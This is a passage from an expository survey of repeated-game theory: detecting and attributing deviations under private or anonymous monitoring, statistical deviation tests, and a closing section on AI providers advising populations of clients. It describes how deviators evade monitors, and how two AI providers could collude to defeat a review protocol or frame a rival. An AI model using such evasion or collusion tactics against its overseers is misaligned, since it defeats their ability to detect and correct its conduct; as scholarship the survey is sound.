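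In the full version, the players send all these messages through their actions, which takes many rounds. Sugaya sets each review's length at 1/√(1 − δ) rounds, where δ is the discount factor, so reviews of 1,000 rounds correspond to δ = 0.999999.

The proof of this theorem still depends on attribution. As Deb, Sugaya and Wolitzky (2019) point out in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Anonymous Random Matching*, each player must be able to identify the others' deviations from private signals alone. The group doesn't need a shared verdict because one player's fallible private judgement is enough to decide how the next player fares.

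### Strangers who meet in pairs

In a large market, people may not know whom they have just dealt with. In models of anonymous random matching, players meet in random pairs every round and see what their partner does, but never learn who it was. Michihiro Kandori in 1992 and Glenn Ellison in 1994 showed that such players can sustain cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma if anyone who meets a defector defects from then on. A single defection would then gradually end cooperation throughout the group, which deters players from defecting.

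Suppose four players have the payoffs given above and see their partners' actions without error. If one defects, two defect in the next round, and with probability 2/3 all four defect in the round after that. The threat of this spread deters the first defection if δ is at least 0.69, compared with 0.5 if the same two players met every time. The players are also willing to spread the defection, because someone who has just met a defector loses 1 by cooperating once more and gains less than 0.45 from slowing the spread.

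This punishment does not require identifying the deviator, but it harms all the innocent players. Once defection has spread, everyone's payoff falls permanently from 2 to 1. A player who always defects, perhaps by mistake, would have the same effect. Deb and colleagues add that players may prefer not to spread the punishment in games where punishing lowers the punisher's own payoff. They also note that, even in the prisoner's dilemma, spreading defection cannot support an agreement that allows some players to defect while others must cooperate.

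Their own theorem covers such cases. They prove that any even number of patient players, at least four, can sustain all feasible payoffs above the minmax levels, provided that every way of dividing the group into pairs can occur and the players can raise or lower each player's payoff separately. The players need no records, cheap talk or public lottery.

The proof shows that the players can recover an unseen name by pooling what they saw. Suppose that four players want to know what player 4 did in a certain round, and the other three report truthfully:

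| | Own action | Partner's action |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 | Cooperated | Defected |
| Player 2 | Cooperated | Cooperated |
| Player 3 | Cooperated | Cooperated |

Every defection has exactly one witness, so the whole group must report as many defections seen as committed. Together, the first three players saw one defection and committed none, so player 4 must have defected against a player who cooperated. If those three had seen as many defections as they committed, player 4 and its partner would have taken the same action. To find out whether both cooperated or both defected, the group could count the players who defected against a defector. Such players come in pairs, so an odd number among the first three would mean player 4 was one of them.

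The players do not have time to discuss every round, so they later check a few chosen at random. They communicate through their actions, taking turns in an order fixed in advance. A player might send "yes" by defecting for T rounds and then cooperating for T rounds, and "no" by doing the reverse. The others mostly cooperate while they listen. A listener who sees defections only in the first half understands "yes", and one who sees them in both halves or neither records an error.

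Someone who defects out of turn can cause an error, but is very unlikely to turn "yes" into "no". If all pairings are equally likely and T is 20, a given listener has about a 0.0003 chance of never meeting the sender in the relevant half. The group punishes everybody after an error, so nobody wants to cause one.

A listener who happens to see only defections might still guess that nobody else received the message, and try to exploit this. To prevent that, a few randomly chosen players occasionally defect on purpose throughout a message. The listener then attributes the unusual run of defections to this interference, which probably spoilt the message for everyone.

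If a check reveals a deviation, all the players hold one another to the minmax level for the rest of the block. They all play the same game, so the same action punishes everyone. In the next block, the player responsible for the deviator lowers the deviator's payoff, and the others receive compensation. The proof thus identifies the deviator from anonymous observations. Each player has a numbered turn to speak, so the group knows whose report is whose even though nobody recognises a partner.

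Deb and colleagues conclude that when players are patient enough, institutions such as credit bureaus and online ratings cannot widen the range of payoffs that a fixed group can sustain. They can only help impatient players or make simpler and more robust agreements possible. The exception for impatient players is important because the block strategies require far more patience than spreading defection, especially in larger groups. Deb and colleagues do not claim that anyone uses these strategies in practice.

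### Would indifferent players keep to the rules?

In a belief-free equilibrium, players gain nothing by breaking the rules, but they gain nothing by following them either. Heller (2017), in *Instability of Belief-free Equilibria*, shows how little it takes to upset such an equilibrium. Imagine a large population in which pairs play the repeated prisoner's dilemma and more successful strategies spread. At first everyone follows the two rules, with δ at 0.9 and signals 90% accurate. Then a few players start to defect all the time. The average payoffs are:

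| | Against a rule-follower | Against a constant defector |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-follower | 1.86 | 0.57 |
| Constant defector | 1.86 | 1 |

Constant defectors earn as much as rule-followers when playing against a rule-follower, because the rules make every way of playing equally good, and they earn more than rule-followers when playing against a constant defector. Constant defectors therefore earn more on average however few they are, and their share grows until cooperation disappears.

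Heller proves that in any game, a belief-free equilibrium is evolutionarily stable only if it consists of playing a stage-game equilibrium in every round. A strategy is evolutionarily stable if, against any other strategy that is a best reply to it, it does better than that other strategy does against itself. Heller obtains similar results for much weaker notions of stability in a large class of games that includes the prisoner's dilemma and many public good games. He also sketches an extension to strategies in which players review conduct over blocks of rounds.

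The rules must also be set very precisely. Suppose the players set β at 0.69 for a discount factor of 0.9, but their true discount factor is 0.95. Each then strictly prefers to cooperate, even after a bad signal, so neither wants to punish. *Blackwell equilibria* are strategies that remain optimal for all high enough discount factors. *Blackwell Equilibria in Repeated Games* shows that with independent private signals, the only Blackwell equilibria in the prisoner's dilemma and similar games repeat the stage-game equilibrium. Heller also cites a theorem by Marcin Peski in which, if players remember only a limited past and have a rich enough set of signals, small private variations in their preferences have the same effect.

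Some evidence suggests that people do not behave as the equilibrium requires. The formula for β implies that players should respond less severely to a bad signal when signals are more accurate, since a milder response is enough to deter defection. In an experiment that Matsushima and two colleagues reported in 2013, which Heller describes, people retaliated more severely when signals were more accurate.

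These objections do not apply equally to every group. In the example with the wrong discount factor, a player who punishes anyway loses only about 0.06 each time. If players ignore losses this small, their strategies still form an ε-equilibrium. Evolutionary instability matters more when players copy whichever strategy earns the highest payoff than when they settle on a strategy and change it only for a clear gain.

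Sugaya and Takahashi (2013), in *Coordination failure in repeated games with private monitoring*, show that belief-free equilibria are also more robust than many ordinary equilibria when a public signal becomes even slightly private. Many ordinary equilibria then break down because the players can no longer be sure of coordinating their next step. Belief-free equilibria generally survive if every player's actions have a distinguishable effect on the signals. Heller concludes from the two findings that constant defection may be the only outcome of the repeated prisoner's dilemma that is robust to small changes both in the signals and in how opponents behave.

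Cooperation can be stable if the players' signals are correlated enough, as under almost-public monitoring, or if the players communicate. In the equilibria with public reports by Compte, Kandori and Matsushima, and Obara, players strictly prefer the agreed actions and are indifferent only about what to report, so a rival strategy cannot spread by acting differently. Heller leaves open whether players with independent signals can achieve stable cooperation without communicating.

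### What players lose by not talking

Sugaya's theorem shows that patient enough players do not need cheap talk. Awaya and Krishna (2019), in *Communication and cooperation in repeated games*, ask what players with a given degree of patience can achieve without it. They measure the quality of monitoring by η, the most that one player's deviation can change the probability of any event in the others' signals. In every equilibrium without communication, the average payoffs are ones that the players could also get in the stage game from a joint plan with the following property: no player could gain more than

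ε = 2ηMδ²/(1 − δ)

by rejecting the plan in advance and always taking one fixed action instead. Here M is the largest payoff in the game, ignoring its sign.

The proof uses a player who takes the same action in every round. The other players can respond only to the extent that their signals change, and their response can lower the player's payoff by at most ε. If deviating permanently would gain the player more than ε when nobody responds, no strategy can deter it.

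In their prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators get 2 each and two defectors get 0. A player who defects alone gets 3 and the other gets −1. Defecting always gains 1, so ε is the largest share of rounds in which either player can cooperate, and M is 3. If a defection changes the other player's signals by only 0.001, the bound is:

| Discount factor | Largest share of rounds with cooperation | Highest equal payoff |
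|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5% | 0.10 |
| 0.99 | 59% | 1.18 |
| 0.999 | No limit from the bound | 2 |

The bound is therefore compatible with Sugaya's theorem. It disappears as players become more patient if the signals stay fixed, but at any fixed level of patience it rules out almost all cooperation when the signals are poor enough.

Communication can help even when a single player's signals contain no information about the other's conduct. In Awaya and Krishna's main example, each player sees one of two signals, which are equally likely whatever anyone does. The two players' signals almost always match if both cooperate, but match only half the time if either defects. Without communication, the players can only defect, because η is 0. If they can talk, they announce their signals after every round and defect permanently after the first mismatch. When δ is 0.9 and honest players' signals differ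 in 0.2% of rounds, each player averages 1.96.

Lying does not help, because a false report makes a mismatch more likely. A mismatch does not show who defected, so talking only lets the players detect a defection, which is enough for Nash reversion. But talking does not always make detection possible. If the signals match only when both players defect, a defector can report a signal at random, and the reports will look the same as if that player had cooperated.

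Awaya and Krishna also give an example in which players cooperate without talking, even though neither player's deviation changes, on average, the signals the other sees. In a version of rock–paper–scissors, both players get 10 if they choose the same action. Otherwise the winner gets 11 and the loser gets 0. In the only stage-game equilibrium, they choose at random and average 7.

After each round, each player privately receives a signal that names one of the three actions, and plays that action in the next round. If both players chose the same action, they receive the same signal. Otherwise, their signals are independent. A player who deviates gets 11 once, but the next signals match only by chance, and the players average 7 each per round until they happen to choose the same action again. This is enough to deter deviation if δ is at least 3/11. The other player punishes the deviator without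 knowing it, by following a signal that is now independent of the deviator's.

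## How noise and group size limit attribution

A group that wants to punish one particular player must decide how much evidence to require. Requiring more evidence reduces false accusations, but it also lets more deviators escape or keep their gains for longer.

### False accusations and delay

Suppose 100 agents each face a test every round, and the test wrongly accuses an innocent agent 1% of the time. If all 100 are innocent and the errors are independent, the test accuses at least one of them in about 63% of rounds (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). If one agent is deviating and the test always catches it, about half of all accusations are still false.

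The damage from false accusations depends on the punishment. If any accusation triggers Nash reversion, cooperation ends after one or two rounds on average. If the punishment applies only to the accused and lasts one round, each innocent agent is punished in 1% of rounds.

The group can make fewer mistakes by collecting evidence over several rounds. Suppose each agent produces its own signal, which is bad with probability 0.1 if the agent complies and 0.5 if it deviates. A bad signal is then 5 times as likely from a deviator as from a compliant agent, and a good signal is 5/9 as likely. The strength of the evidence is the product of these factors over all rounds. In 18 rounds, an agent that always deviates typically produces about nine bad signals and nine good ones, which gives a product of (5 × 5/9)⁹, or about 10,000 to 1.

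For an innocent agent, the factor in each round averages 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 5/9 = 1, so the evidence does not grow on average. Ville's inequality then implies that an innocent agent's evidence has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of reaching 10,000, however long the game lasts. With 100 agents, the chance that the group ever accuses an innocent one is at most 1%.

This accuracy requires a longer delay. An 18-round delay raises the required discount factor from 0.33 to 0.94 under the earlier condition for Nash reversion in the contribution game, δᵈ ≥ 1/3. The table shows results for different group sizes, with the same payoffs and the same 1% limit on the probability of ever accusing an innocent agent.

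| Agents | Evidence needed | Rounds to catch a constant deviator | Discount factor needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 300 to 1 | 11 | 0.91 |
| 100 | 10,000 to 1 | 18 | 0.94 |
| 10,000 | 1,000,000 to 1 | 27 | 0.96 |
| 1,000,000 | 100,000,000 to 1 | 36 | 0.97 |

Group size matters little here because evidence multiplies from round to round, so identifying a deviator among ten times as many agents takes only four or five more rounds. Weak signals are a much bigger problem. If deviating raised the chance of a bad signal only from 0.10 to 0.15, reaching a likelihood ratio of 10,000 to 1 would take about 750 rounds, and the discount factor would have to be at least 0.9985.

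All this assumes that each agent has a signal of its own. If the signals fit two suspects equally well, as they can when pairwise full rank fails, observing more rounds does not help tell them apart.

A deviator who knows the test can also evade it. An agent that deviates in only a quarter of rounds, chosen at random, has less than a 5% chance of ever being caught, because the test is designed to detect constant deviation. An agent that complies for 100 rounds builds up enough evidence in its favour to then deviate for about 90 rounds, instead of 18, before the evidence against it reaches 10,000 to 1.

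### Test-then-Punish

For players who have agreed to randomise, Capitaine and colleagues design a test that works without assuming in advance how a player might cheat. For each player, the test multiplies the following ratio over all rounds:

(estimated frequency of the action the player took) / (agreed probability of that action).

The estimate uses the player's own earlier choices, plus one imaginary use of each action so that no estimate is zero. If the agreement calls for a fair coin toss and the player picks the same action t times in a row, the product is 2ᵗ/(t + 1), so six identical choices give evidence of only about 9 to 1.

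With N players, the test rejects the hypothesis of honest play when any one player's product reaches N/γ, where γ is the highest acceptable chance of ever punishing by mistake. The players then revert to a Nash equilibrium. For three players and a γ of 1%, the threshold is 300, which a player reaches after 12 identical choices.

The test identifies the deviator because each player has a separate product, but the punishment does not depend on who deviated. Identification is possible only because the players already see who took which action. The test determines whether a player has cheated, and would not help players who see a bad outcome without knowing who caused it.

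The resulting folk theorem has the same form as the one for Nash reversion, with an allowance for delay and error. Let b be a player's best possible payoff, v the agreed payoff and u the payoff under punishment. For every player, the discount factor must satisfy

δ^τ ≥ (b − (1 − γ)v)/(b − u),

where τ is the longest expected time to catch a deviation of at least a chosen size ε. The size of a deviation is the most that it changes the probability of any set of actions. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, each player then gets between (1 − γ)v and v, and nobody can gain more than ε + γ by deviating. Patient players can therefore come close to any feasible payoffs that give each at least the stage-game equilibrium payoff. The catch is that the proven limit on τ grows like 1/ε⁵ for small deviations, so a tenfold smaller deviation could take up to 100,000 times as long to detect.

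This version deters only unchanging deviations. Here too, a long honest record protects a player who deviates later, because the estimated frequencies change slowly. The block-by-block version removes that protection by having players compare the frequency of each action within the block with its agreed probability, and punish if the gap is too large. A player can still take the most profitable actions early in a block and balance them with less profitable ones later, but this gains little if players barely discount within a block.

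The blocks have to be long. Suppose three players toss fair coins and the test allows each player's frequencies to be off by up to 5 percentage points. Capitaine and colleagues' bound guarantees a false-alarm rate of at most 1% per block only if blocks last about 1,400 rounds. If a shirker in the contribution game could go unpunished for that long, deterrence would need a discount factor of about 0.999. Each block also brings a new chance of a false alarm, so even honest players will almost certainly end up in permanent punishment eventually.

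Capitaine and colleagues compare their method to anti-doping rules. The Athlete Biological Passport tracks an athlete's biological markers over time and leads to sanctions when natural variation becomes unlikely to explain the changes. Unlike Nash reversion, these sanctions punish only the athlete.

### Anytime Detection of Strategic Deviations

*Anytime Detection of Strategic Deviations in Multi-Agent Systems* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) assigns testing to an outside monitor. The monitor sees all actions and knows what each player would have earned from every alternative action, but does not need to know which equilibrium the players are supposed to follow. The test assumes that behaviour follows the same probabilities in every round.

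For each player i and alternative action a′, let X be the payoff that player i received minus the payoff that a′ would have brought, with payoffs between 0 and 1. The monitor starts with a value of 1 and multiplies it every round by

1 − λX,

where λ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how strongly the value reacts. Since the best λ depends on the unknown size of the deviation, the monitor averages the results over all values of λ. In a Nash equilibrium of the stage game, no alternative does better on average, so the value has no tendency to grow. The monitor raises an alarm when any value reaches the total number of actions, summed over players, divided by α. If the players are in equilibrium, the chance of ever raising an alarm is at most α.

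Each alarm flags a player, who may not be the one who deviated. In matching pennies, player 1 wins if two coins show the same side, and player 2 wins if they differ. In equilibrium both choose at random. Suppose player 1 starts choosing heads every time while player 2 goes on choosing at random. Player 1 still wins half the time and could do no better, so player 1's values do not tend to grow. But player 2 could now win every round by choosing tails. With α at 5%, the monitor flags player 2 after about 18 rounds, although only player 1 changed behaviour. The test correctly detects a departure from equilibrium, but it flags the player who could do better by changing strategy.

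For the same reason, the test cannot be used to police a cooperative agreement. In the contribution game, each contributor earns 0.4 less per round than it would by shirking. With the same α, the monitor would flag all three agents after 30 rounds if they kept contributing, but it would never flag agents who always shirked. The test could therefore be useful for finding collusion, an application that Gauthier and colleagues mention.

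They also offer a test of whether players comply with prescribed strategies in games where conditions change from round to round. In each round, the monitor divides the probability of each player's action under a suspected deviation by its probability under the prescribed strategy. It multiplies each player's ratios across rounds and raises an alarm when any player's product reaches the number of players divided by α. The 18-round calculation above uses the same method on signals instead of actions. Each product depends only on that player's own choices in the conditions at the time, so this test does identify the deviator.

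In one experiment, an attacker in a simple grid soccer game sometimes played a more timid strategy than the prescribed one. In another, a predator that should have moved at random sometimes chased its prey, and the monitor did not know how often. In both, detection time grew roughly as 1/ε², where ε is the weight on the deviant strategy, so a deviator who cheats half as much takes about four times as long to detect.

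Another experiment used a two-player game in which either of two alternative actions would have brought about 0.033 more per round. For gains this small, the expected detection time is guaranteed only to be at most about 90,000 rounds. Gauthier and colleagues speed up detection by accepting a weaker guarantee, which limits the expected share of false alarms among all alarms. With this limit, α, set at 20%, a single value had to reach 20 to raise an alarm, but two values could raise one if both reached 10. In all 300 runs, this method raised an alarm at least as early as the method with the stronger guarantee. It may suit a monitor looking for cases to investigate, but it is a weak basis for automatic punishment if up to a fifth of the accusations may be false on average.

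### When signals reveal little about any one player

In the table above, large groups could still identify deviators because every agent had its own signal. But agents often see only a total, such as a market price, and each agent's effect on it shrinks as the group grows.

Pai, Roth and Ullman (2018), in *An Anti-Folk Theorem for Large Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring*, measure this effect with differential privacy, a condition that computer scientists developed to protect personal data. Signals are (ε, γ)-differentially private if, whenever one player changes action, the probability P of any event in the signals and its new probability P′ satisfy

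P ≤ e^ε P′ + γ,

and the same with P and P′ exchanged. When ε and γ are small, the signals are almost equally likely whatever any one player does.

Suppose payoffs lie between 0 and 1. A player who gains G by deviating for one round gains (1 − δ)G in average payoff. The deviation changes the distribution of signals so little that the expected loss in later rounds is at most δ(ε + γ). An equilibrium can therefore stop a player from taking the gain only if

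G ≤ (ε + γ)δ/(1 − δ).

If the right-hand side is close to zero, the players must play almost an equilibrium of the stage game in every round. With public signals, that means an approximate Nash equilibrium. With private signals, it means an approximate correlated equilibrium, in which the players' choices may also depend on related private information. (For private signals, Pai and colleagues assume that every signal a player might receive is possible whatever the others do.)

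The condition covers all players' signals together, so pooling them would reveal no more. Awaya and Krishna's limit on cooperation without communication is different because players could sometimes overcome it by comparing signals.

Random inspection illustrates the bound. Suppose everyone learns the actions of k randomly chosen players out of n. The others can respond to a deviator only if the inspection includes that player, so ε is 0 and γ is k/n. If complying lowers each player's payoff by 0.25 a round and the group inspects ten players, the discount factor must be at least 0.71 with 100 players and at least 0.996 with 10,000. If the group instead inspects a tenth of its members, the bound stays at 0.71 for any group size.

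Pai and colleagues show that a similar collapse occurs when players see only a noisy count of how many chose each action, or when firms see only a market price that also depends on random demand. For a fixed discount factor, the most any firm can be induced to give up shrinks to zero as the number of firms grows, so collusion eventually fails. The result also rules out equilibria much worse than those of the stage game.

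### How much information per player

In *Repeated Games with Many Players*, Sugaya and Wolitzky (2026) let group size, patience and monitoring quality vary together. They point out that without noise, a single public signal showing whether anybody defected can sustain cooperation in a group of any size. But suppose each player who means to cooperate accidentally defects 1% of the time. A deliberate defection then changes the signal only if nobody else defects. The chance of that is 37% with 100 players, but only about 1 in 23,000 with 1,000 players.

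In their general model, each player's action produces an individual outcome, such as success or failure at a task. The noise in these outcomes is independent across players, and every outcome has probability at least π whatever the player does. The signal depends on the outcomes alone. Its channel capacity C is the most that it can reduce uncertainty about the outcomes, and this is never more than the natural logarithm of the number of possible signals. Take the most that each player could gain by changing their behaviour while the others' stayed the same, averaged over the whole game. Sugaya and Wolitzky prove that, in any Nash equilibrium, the average of these gains across all N players is at most

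√( δ/(1 − δ) × C/N ) × √2(1 − 2π)/π × R,

where R is the range of payoffs. The crucial ratio is (1 − δ)N/C, the discount rate divided by the information per player. When it is very large, the bound is close to zero and players behave almost as they would in a single round.

The bound is more useful for showing how these quantities trade off than for giving exact numbers. Suppose the signal has two possible values, R is 1 and δ is 0.99. If π is 0.4, the bound rules out an agreement that requires every player to give up 0.25 a round only in groups of more than about 550 players. If π is 0.1, that threshold rises to about 140,000.

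If the players see only a signal with a fixed number of values, 1/(1 − δ) must grow at least in proportion to the number of players, N. Earlier arguments, such as Pai and colleagues', required it to grow only with the square root of N. Pai and colleagues' bound applies to every round, while Sugaya and Wolitzky's applies to the game as a whole. Group size need not be an obstacle when each player has a separate rating, or when players meet in random pairs and each sees what their partner does, because the total information then grows with the group.

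Sugaya and Wolitzky's bound also covers private signals, even those only a mediator sees, so it limits what any scheme for sharing information could achieve. Because the bound applies to an average across players, a few players can still face strong temptations. If one seller serves thousands of buyers and only the seller is tempted to cheat, the group needs to watch only the seller.

The assumption of independent noise is essential. If noise is independent only between groups of K players, KC replaces C in the bound. If all players share the same noise, the bound no longer depends on N.

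Sugaya and Wolitzky also prove a near-converse of the impossibility result. Suppose each player's outcome becomes public with an independent probability of about C/N. Players can then sustain any payoffs that give everyone more, by a fixed margin, than some average of stage-game equilibrium payoffs, if (1 − δ)N log N/C approaches zero. This expression differs from the ratio in the impossibility result only by a factor of log N, which is about 9 for 10,000 players and 14 for a million.

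The proof gives each player a score over a long block of rounds, based only on signals about that player, and rewards or punishes the player based on that score. If any score becomes extreme, the scheme breaks down for everybody until the block ends. The block must be long enough to make it unlikely that any of the N players gets an extreme score. This requirement is why log N appears in the theorem and why the delays in the table grow with the logarithm of group size. The theorem requires a separate, independent signal about each player, and Sugaya and Wolitzky do not know whether it holds without one.

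### Why large groups need names

Collective punishment scales much worse with group size. Sugaya and Wolitzky consider equilibria in which all players' future payoffs move together in fixed proportions, as they do in a price war between identical firms. Cooperation is then impossible unless 1/(1 − δ) is exponentially large in the number of players. This is true even if everyone sees every individual outcome.

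Suppose each worker in a large team has a bad outcome with probability 0.1 after working and 0.5 after shirking. The team punishes everyone if there are too many bad outcomes. Let g be the gain from shirking for one round, and suppose cooperation is also worth g a round to each worker. Mistaken punishments must then not reduce each worker's payoff by more than g a round on average.

- With 10 workers, the team can punish everyone after more than 3 bad outcomes. The punishment has to cost each worker about 56g.
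- With 100 workers, it has to wait for more than 32 bad outcomes. One worker's shirking is so unlikely to tip the balance that the punishment has to cost each worker about 3 billion times g.

If the team instead punishes each worker for their own bad outcomes, a punishment of 2.5g is enough for a team of any size.

Sugaya and Wolitzky see the same pattern in the Federation of Quebec Maple Syrup Producers, a legal cartel with more than 7,000 members. The cartel monitors each member's sales and punishes those who break its rules with fines, seizure of their syrup and ultimately the loss of their farms, rather than relying on the threat of a price war.

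Recognising one another may not be enough for players to sustain cooperation if some of them never cooperate. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2020), in *Do a Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel?*, study a prisoner's dilemma between randomly matched partners in which any player may be one of these "bad types". If players are anonymous and the number of bad types is sufficiently unpredictable, cooperation is impossible in large groups. Letting players recognise one another helps little, since cooperation still fails when (1 − δ)√N is large. Together, the players see enough in a single round to identify every bad type, but each player has only a small part of that information.

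In later work, Sugaya and Wolitzky find that cooperation can survive defectors only if the group can hold their payoff below the population average. A large group almost certainly contains some defectors. If punishing them lowers everyone else's payoffs too much, the remaining players do better by defecting as well.

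## When many agents follow the same AI model

In large groups, attribution is easiest when each agent produces a separate signal. But even a group that sees exactly what every agent did may not know whom to punish, because many of the agents may be acting on advice from the same AI model. In *Sustaining Cooperation in Populations Guided by AI*, Shaki, Hartman and colleagues (2026) prove a folk theorem for this case, where the responsible party advises the agents instead of acting directly.

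### Providers and clients

Their model starts from a one-round game with several roles, such as buyer and seller. A vast population of clients fills each role, and in every round they are randomly assigned to separate copies of the game. Each client follows the advice of one AI provider. A provider may advise its clients differently, and it aims to maximize their average payoff. The providers are therefore the players of the repeated game, and a single deviation by a provider can change what millions of clients do.

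Everyone knows what share of the participants in each role each provider advises. After a round, a provider sees every action in its own clients' games, but not who advised the other participants. Because the population is so large, the provider can work out from this exactly what share of the clients in each role took each action.

Shared advice can matter even in a single round. In the contribution game, a client who contributes loses 0.4 and gives each of the other two 0.6. Suppose a provider advises a share p of the clients in every role. On average, 2p of the other two are also its clients, so telling all its clients to contribute changes their average payoff by 1.2p − 0.4, which is a gain if p is above 1/3. If one provider has 70% of the clients and another has 30%, the larger one advises contributing and the smaller one advises shirking. The larger provider's clients then average 0.44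 and the smaller one's average 0.84.

Shaki and colleagues find the same disadvantage for a very large provider in the prisoner's dilemma. In a game that rewards siding with the majority, the larger of two providers does better, and in another game a medium-sized one does best. In a single round, if every provider advises only one role, sharing a provider makes no difference, and the possible outcomes are exactly the Nash equilibria of the underlying game.

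### The heist

The paper's main example of the attribution problem is a heist by a planner, a burglar and a driver. Investigators ask each of them to name one of the other two as responsible. If each robber is named once, the evidence is inconclusive and all three get 0. If two name the third, the third pays a fine of 2.1 (in thousands of dollars) and the other two get 1 each for their help. Three providers advise the robbers:

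| | Share of planners | Share of burglars | Share of drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planners' provider | 80% | 10% | 10% |
| Burglars' provider | 10% | 80% | 10% |
| Drivers' provider | 10% | 10% | 80% |

Under the agreement, planners name the burglar, burglars name the driver and drivers name the planner, so nobody pays a fine. (Like other folk theorems, this one makes no distinction between agreements that serve the public and agreements that don't.)

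In a single round, each provider would gain by breaking the agreement. If the planners' provider tells its planners to name the driver, each planner gets 1, as does the burglar in the same game, and the driver pays the fine. Some of those drivers are the provider's own clients, but its average payoff still rises by 0.8 + 0.08 − 0.168, or about 0.71.

Suppose the providers notice that 1% of burglars have named the planner instead of the driver. The burglars' provider could have caused this by changing its advice to one in 80 of its burglars. Either of the other two providers could have caused it by changing its advice to one in ten of its own burglars. The observed shares are the same in all three cases.

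The drivers' provider would gain about 0.016 per client from this change, because most of the drivers who benefit are its clients. The burglars' provider would gain only about 0.009 per client, though it may look like the likelier suspect because it advises most burglars.

If the providers knew who was responsible, they could easily deter the deviation. To punish the planners' provider, the other two tell all their burglars and drivers to name the planner. Shaki and colleagues count only the 80% of burglars and 80% of drivers that these two providers mainly serve, so both robbers name the planner in 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of games. They assume that the punished provider's clients get the maximum of 1 in every other case. Its average payoff is then at most

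0.8 × (0.64 × (−2.1) + 0.36 × 1) + 0.1 × 1 + 0.1 × 1 = −0.5872.

The true figure is lower. Together the two punishers advise 90% of burglars and 90% of drivers, so both robbers name the planner in at least 81% of games, which lowers the bound to about −1.01. Under either bound, the punished provider does worse than the 0 it gets under the agreement. The punishment also harms innocent providers' clients, because one planner in five follows another provider's advice.

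### Reviews and secret tests

Shaki and colleagues prove that sufficiently patient providers can come as close as they like to any feasible payoffs that give each more than its minmax level. The strategies form an ε-equilibrium for any ε above 0, however small. They work as follows:

1. One provider at a time is under review, for a block of T rounds.
2. In most rounds, that provider follows the agreement. With a small probability p, it instead makes a test move: it picks an action at random for each role and tells all its clients in that role to take it. The other providers don't know when this will happen.
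3. At the end of the block, the providers check whether any round showed a larger change than the provider under review could have caused alone. If so, they clear it and review the next one.
4. If not, they count the rounds in which clients' actions differed from the agreement. If the share of such rounds is above 3p, the others hold the provider to its minmax level for a fixed number of rounds and then review it again.
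5. Otherwise, a new review of the same provider begins.

Suppose the planners' provider is under review and the drivers' provider secretly tells its burglars to name the planner. In most rounds, 10% of burglars name the planner, which the planners' provider could have caused alone. Eventually, as a test move, the planners' provider's burglars are also told to name the planner. The share then rises to 20%. Since the planners' provider advises only 10% of burglars, somebody else must have deviated.

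This evidence clears one provider without identifying the deviator. The review then moves on until it reaches the drivers' provider. If that provider is the only deviator, no evidence of this kind can clear it, because the change can't be larger than the provider could cause alone. Mediators can use secret tests to check whether witnesses are watching, but here the suspect carries out the tests, and the tests protect the suspect.

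The 1994 folk theorem for public signals uses similar random tests, but it only covers players with finitely many actions. A provider has infinitely many, because each way of dividing its clients among different instructions is a separate action.

A deviator who is not under review gains little, because rare deviations affect few rounds, and if it deviates often, one of its deviations will probably coincide with a matching test. Half of all test moves tell burglars to name the planner, so with p at 1%, each deviation by the drivers' provider has a 0.5% chance of exposure. A provider that deviates in every round is exposed after about 200 rounds on average.

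A provider under review can deviate in up to 3% of rounds without being punished. In the heist, that could gain the planners' provider about 0.02 a round, which is one reason the equilibrium is only approximate. If the provider deviates more often, it is punished. With the bound of −0.5872, a punishment 1.7 times as long as the block is enough to cancel the gain, even if the provider earned 1 in every round of the block.

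The providers need long blocks to prevent one of them from framing another. The payoffs in each heist add up to either 0 or −0.1, so if the punished provider gets −1.01 or less, the other two get at least 0.9 between them. Under the agreement they get 0, so they would gain if an innocent rival were convicted.

Suppose the blocks last 1,000 rounds. An honest provider makes about ten test moves per block and has less than a one in ten million chance of making more than 30. But if the drivers' provider deviated in 30 rounds, it would avoid a matching test 86% of the time, and the planners' provider would then almost certainly take the blame. With blocks of 30,000 rounds, the drivers' provider would need about 640 deviations, and a matching test would expose it about 96% of the time.

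Longer blocks require more patience. The planners' provider could break the agreement openly during full reviews of the other two, gaining 0.71 a round for 60,000 rounds. A change that large proves that the provider under review is innocent, but the next review starts only when the block ends. The discount factor δ must be at least 0.9999995 to keep the gain below 0.02 when averaged over the whole game. 60,000 rounds would last six weeks at one round a minute, or 164 years at one a day.

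### Limits of the guarantee

The theorem does not show that the other providers would want to carry out a punishment once it is due. They would in the heist, where punishing is profitable, but in other games punishing might hurt them more than the deviation did, and the protocol contains no bonus for punishers.

Laclau and Tomala's equilibria give players a reason to punish, but their players cannot run secret tests, so the agreed payoffs must satisfy joint rationality. The providers' tests remove that restriction because they eventually distinguish between the suspects.

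Two providers that deviate together can defeat the protocol. While the first is under review, the second adds its own change. The total change is then more than the first could have caused, so the other providers clear the first. The first then does the same for the second, and the review can continue indefinitely without convicting either.

Punishment also depends on the providers having different kinds of clients. Suppose each of the three providers advised a third of the planners, a third of the burglars and a third of the drivers. A provider that knew what the other two were telling their clients could then give its own clients the same mix of advice. Its clients would average the same payoff as the whole population, which in the heist is never below about −0.03, so the other providers could barely punish it.

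General-purpose chatbots may be closer to this second case. Pew Research Center's *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups* (2026) reports that 61% of adults under 30 use ChatGPT, compared with 19% of those aged 65 and over. The figures for Google's Gemini are 30% and 11%. Younger adults use both far more, but the ratio of ChatGPT users to Gemini users is similar in the two groups, at about 2.0 for the younger and 1.7 for the older. Age is only a rough stand-in for a role in a game, and use of specialised services, such as one that advises only landlords, could differ much more between roles.

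### Do deployed systems fit the model?

Shaki and colleagues present their theorem as forward-looking and do not claim that it describes current systems. It has attracted little published discussion so far. *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026), which studies AI agents in a sustainability game, cites it, but no direct reply or extension seems to have appeared. Other research can be used to check the theorem's main assumptions.

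The clearing rule depends on knowing how many clients each provider has in each role. Suppose the others believe that the planners' provider advises 10% of burglars, but it actually advises 8%. A rival could then redirect 2% of burglars in every round without causing a change that clears the planners' provider, and the planners' provider would take the blame. If it actually advises 12%, a guilty planners' provider could clear itself with its own test moves.

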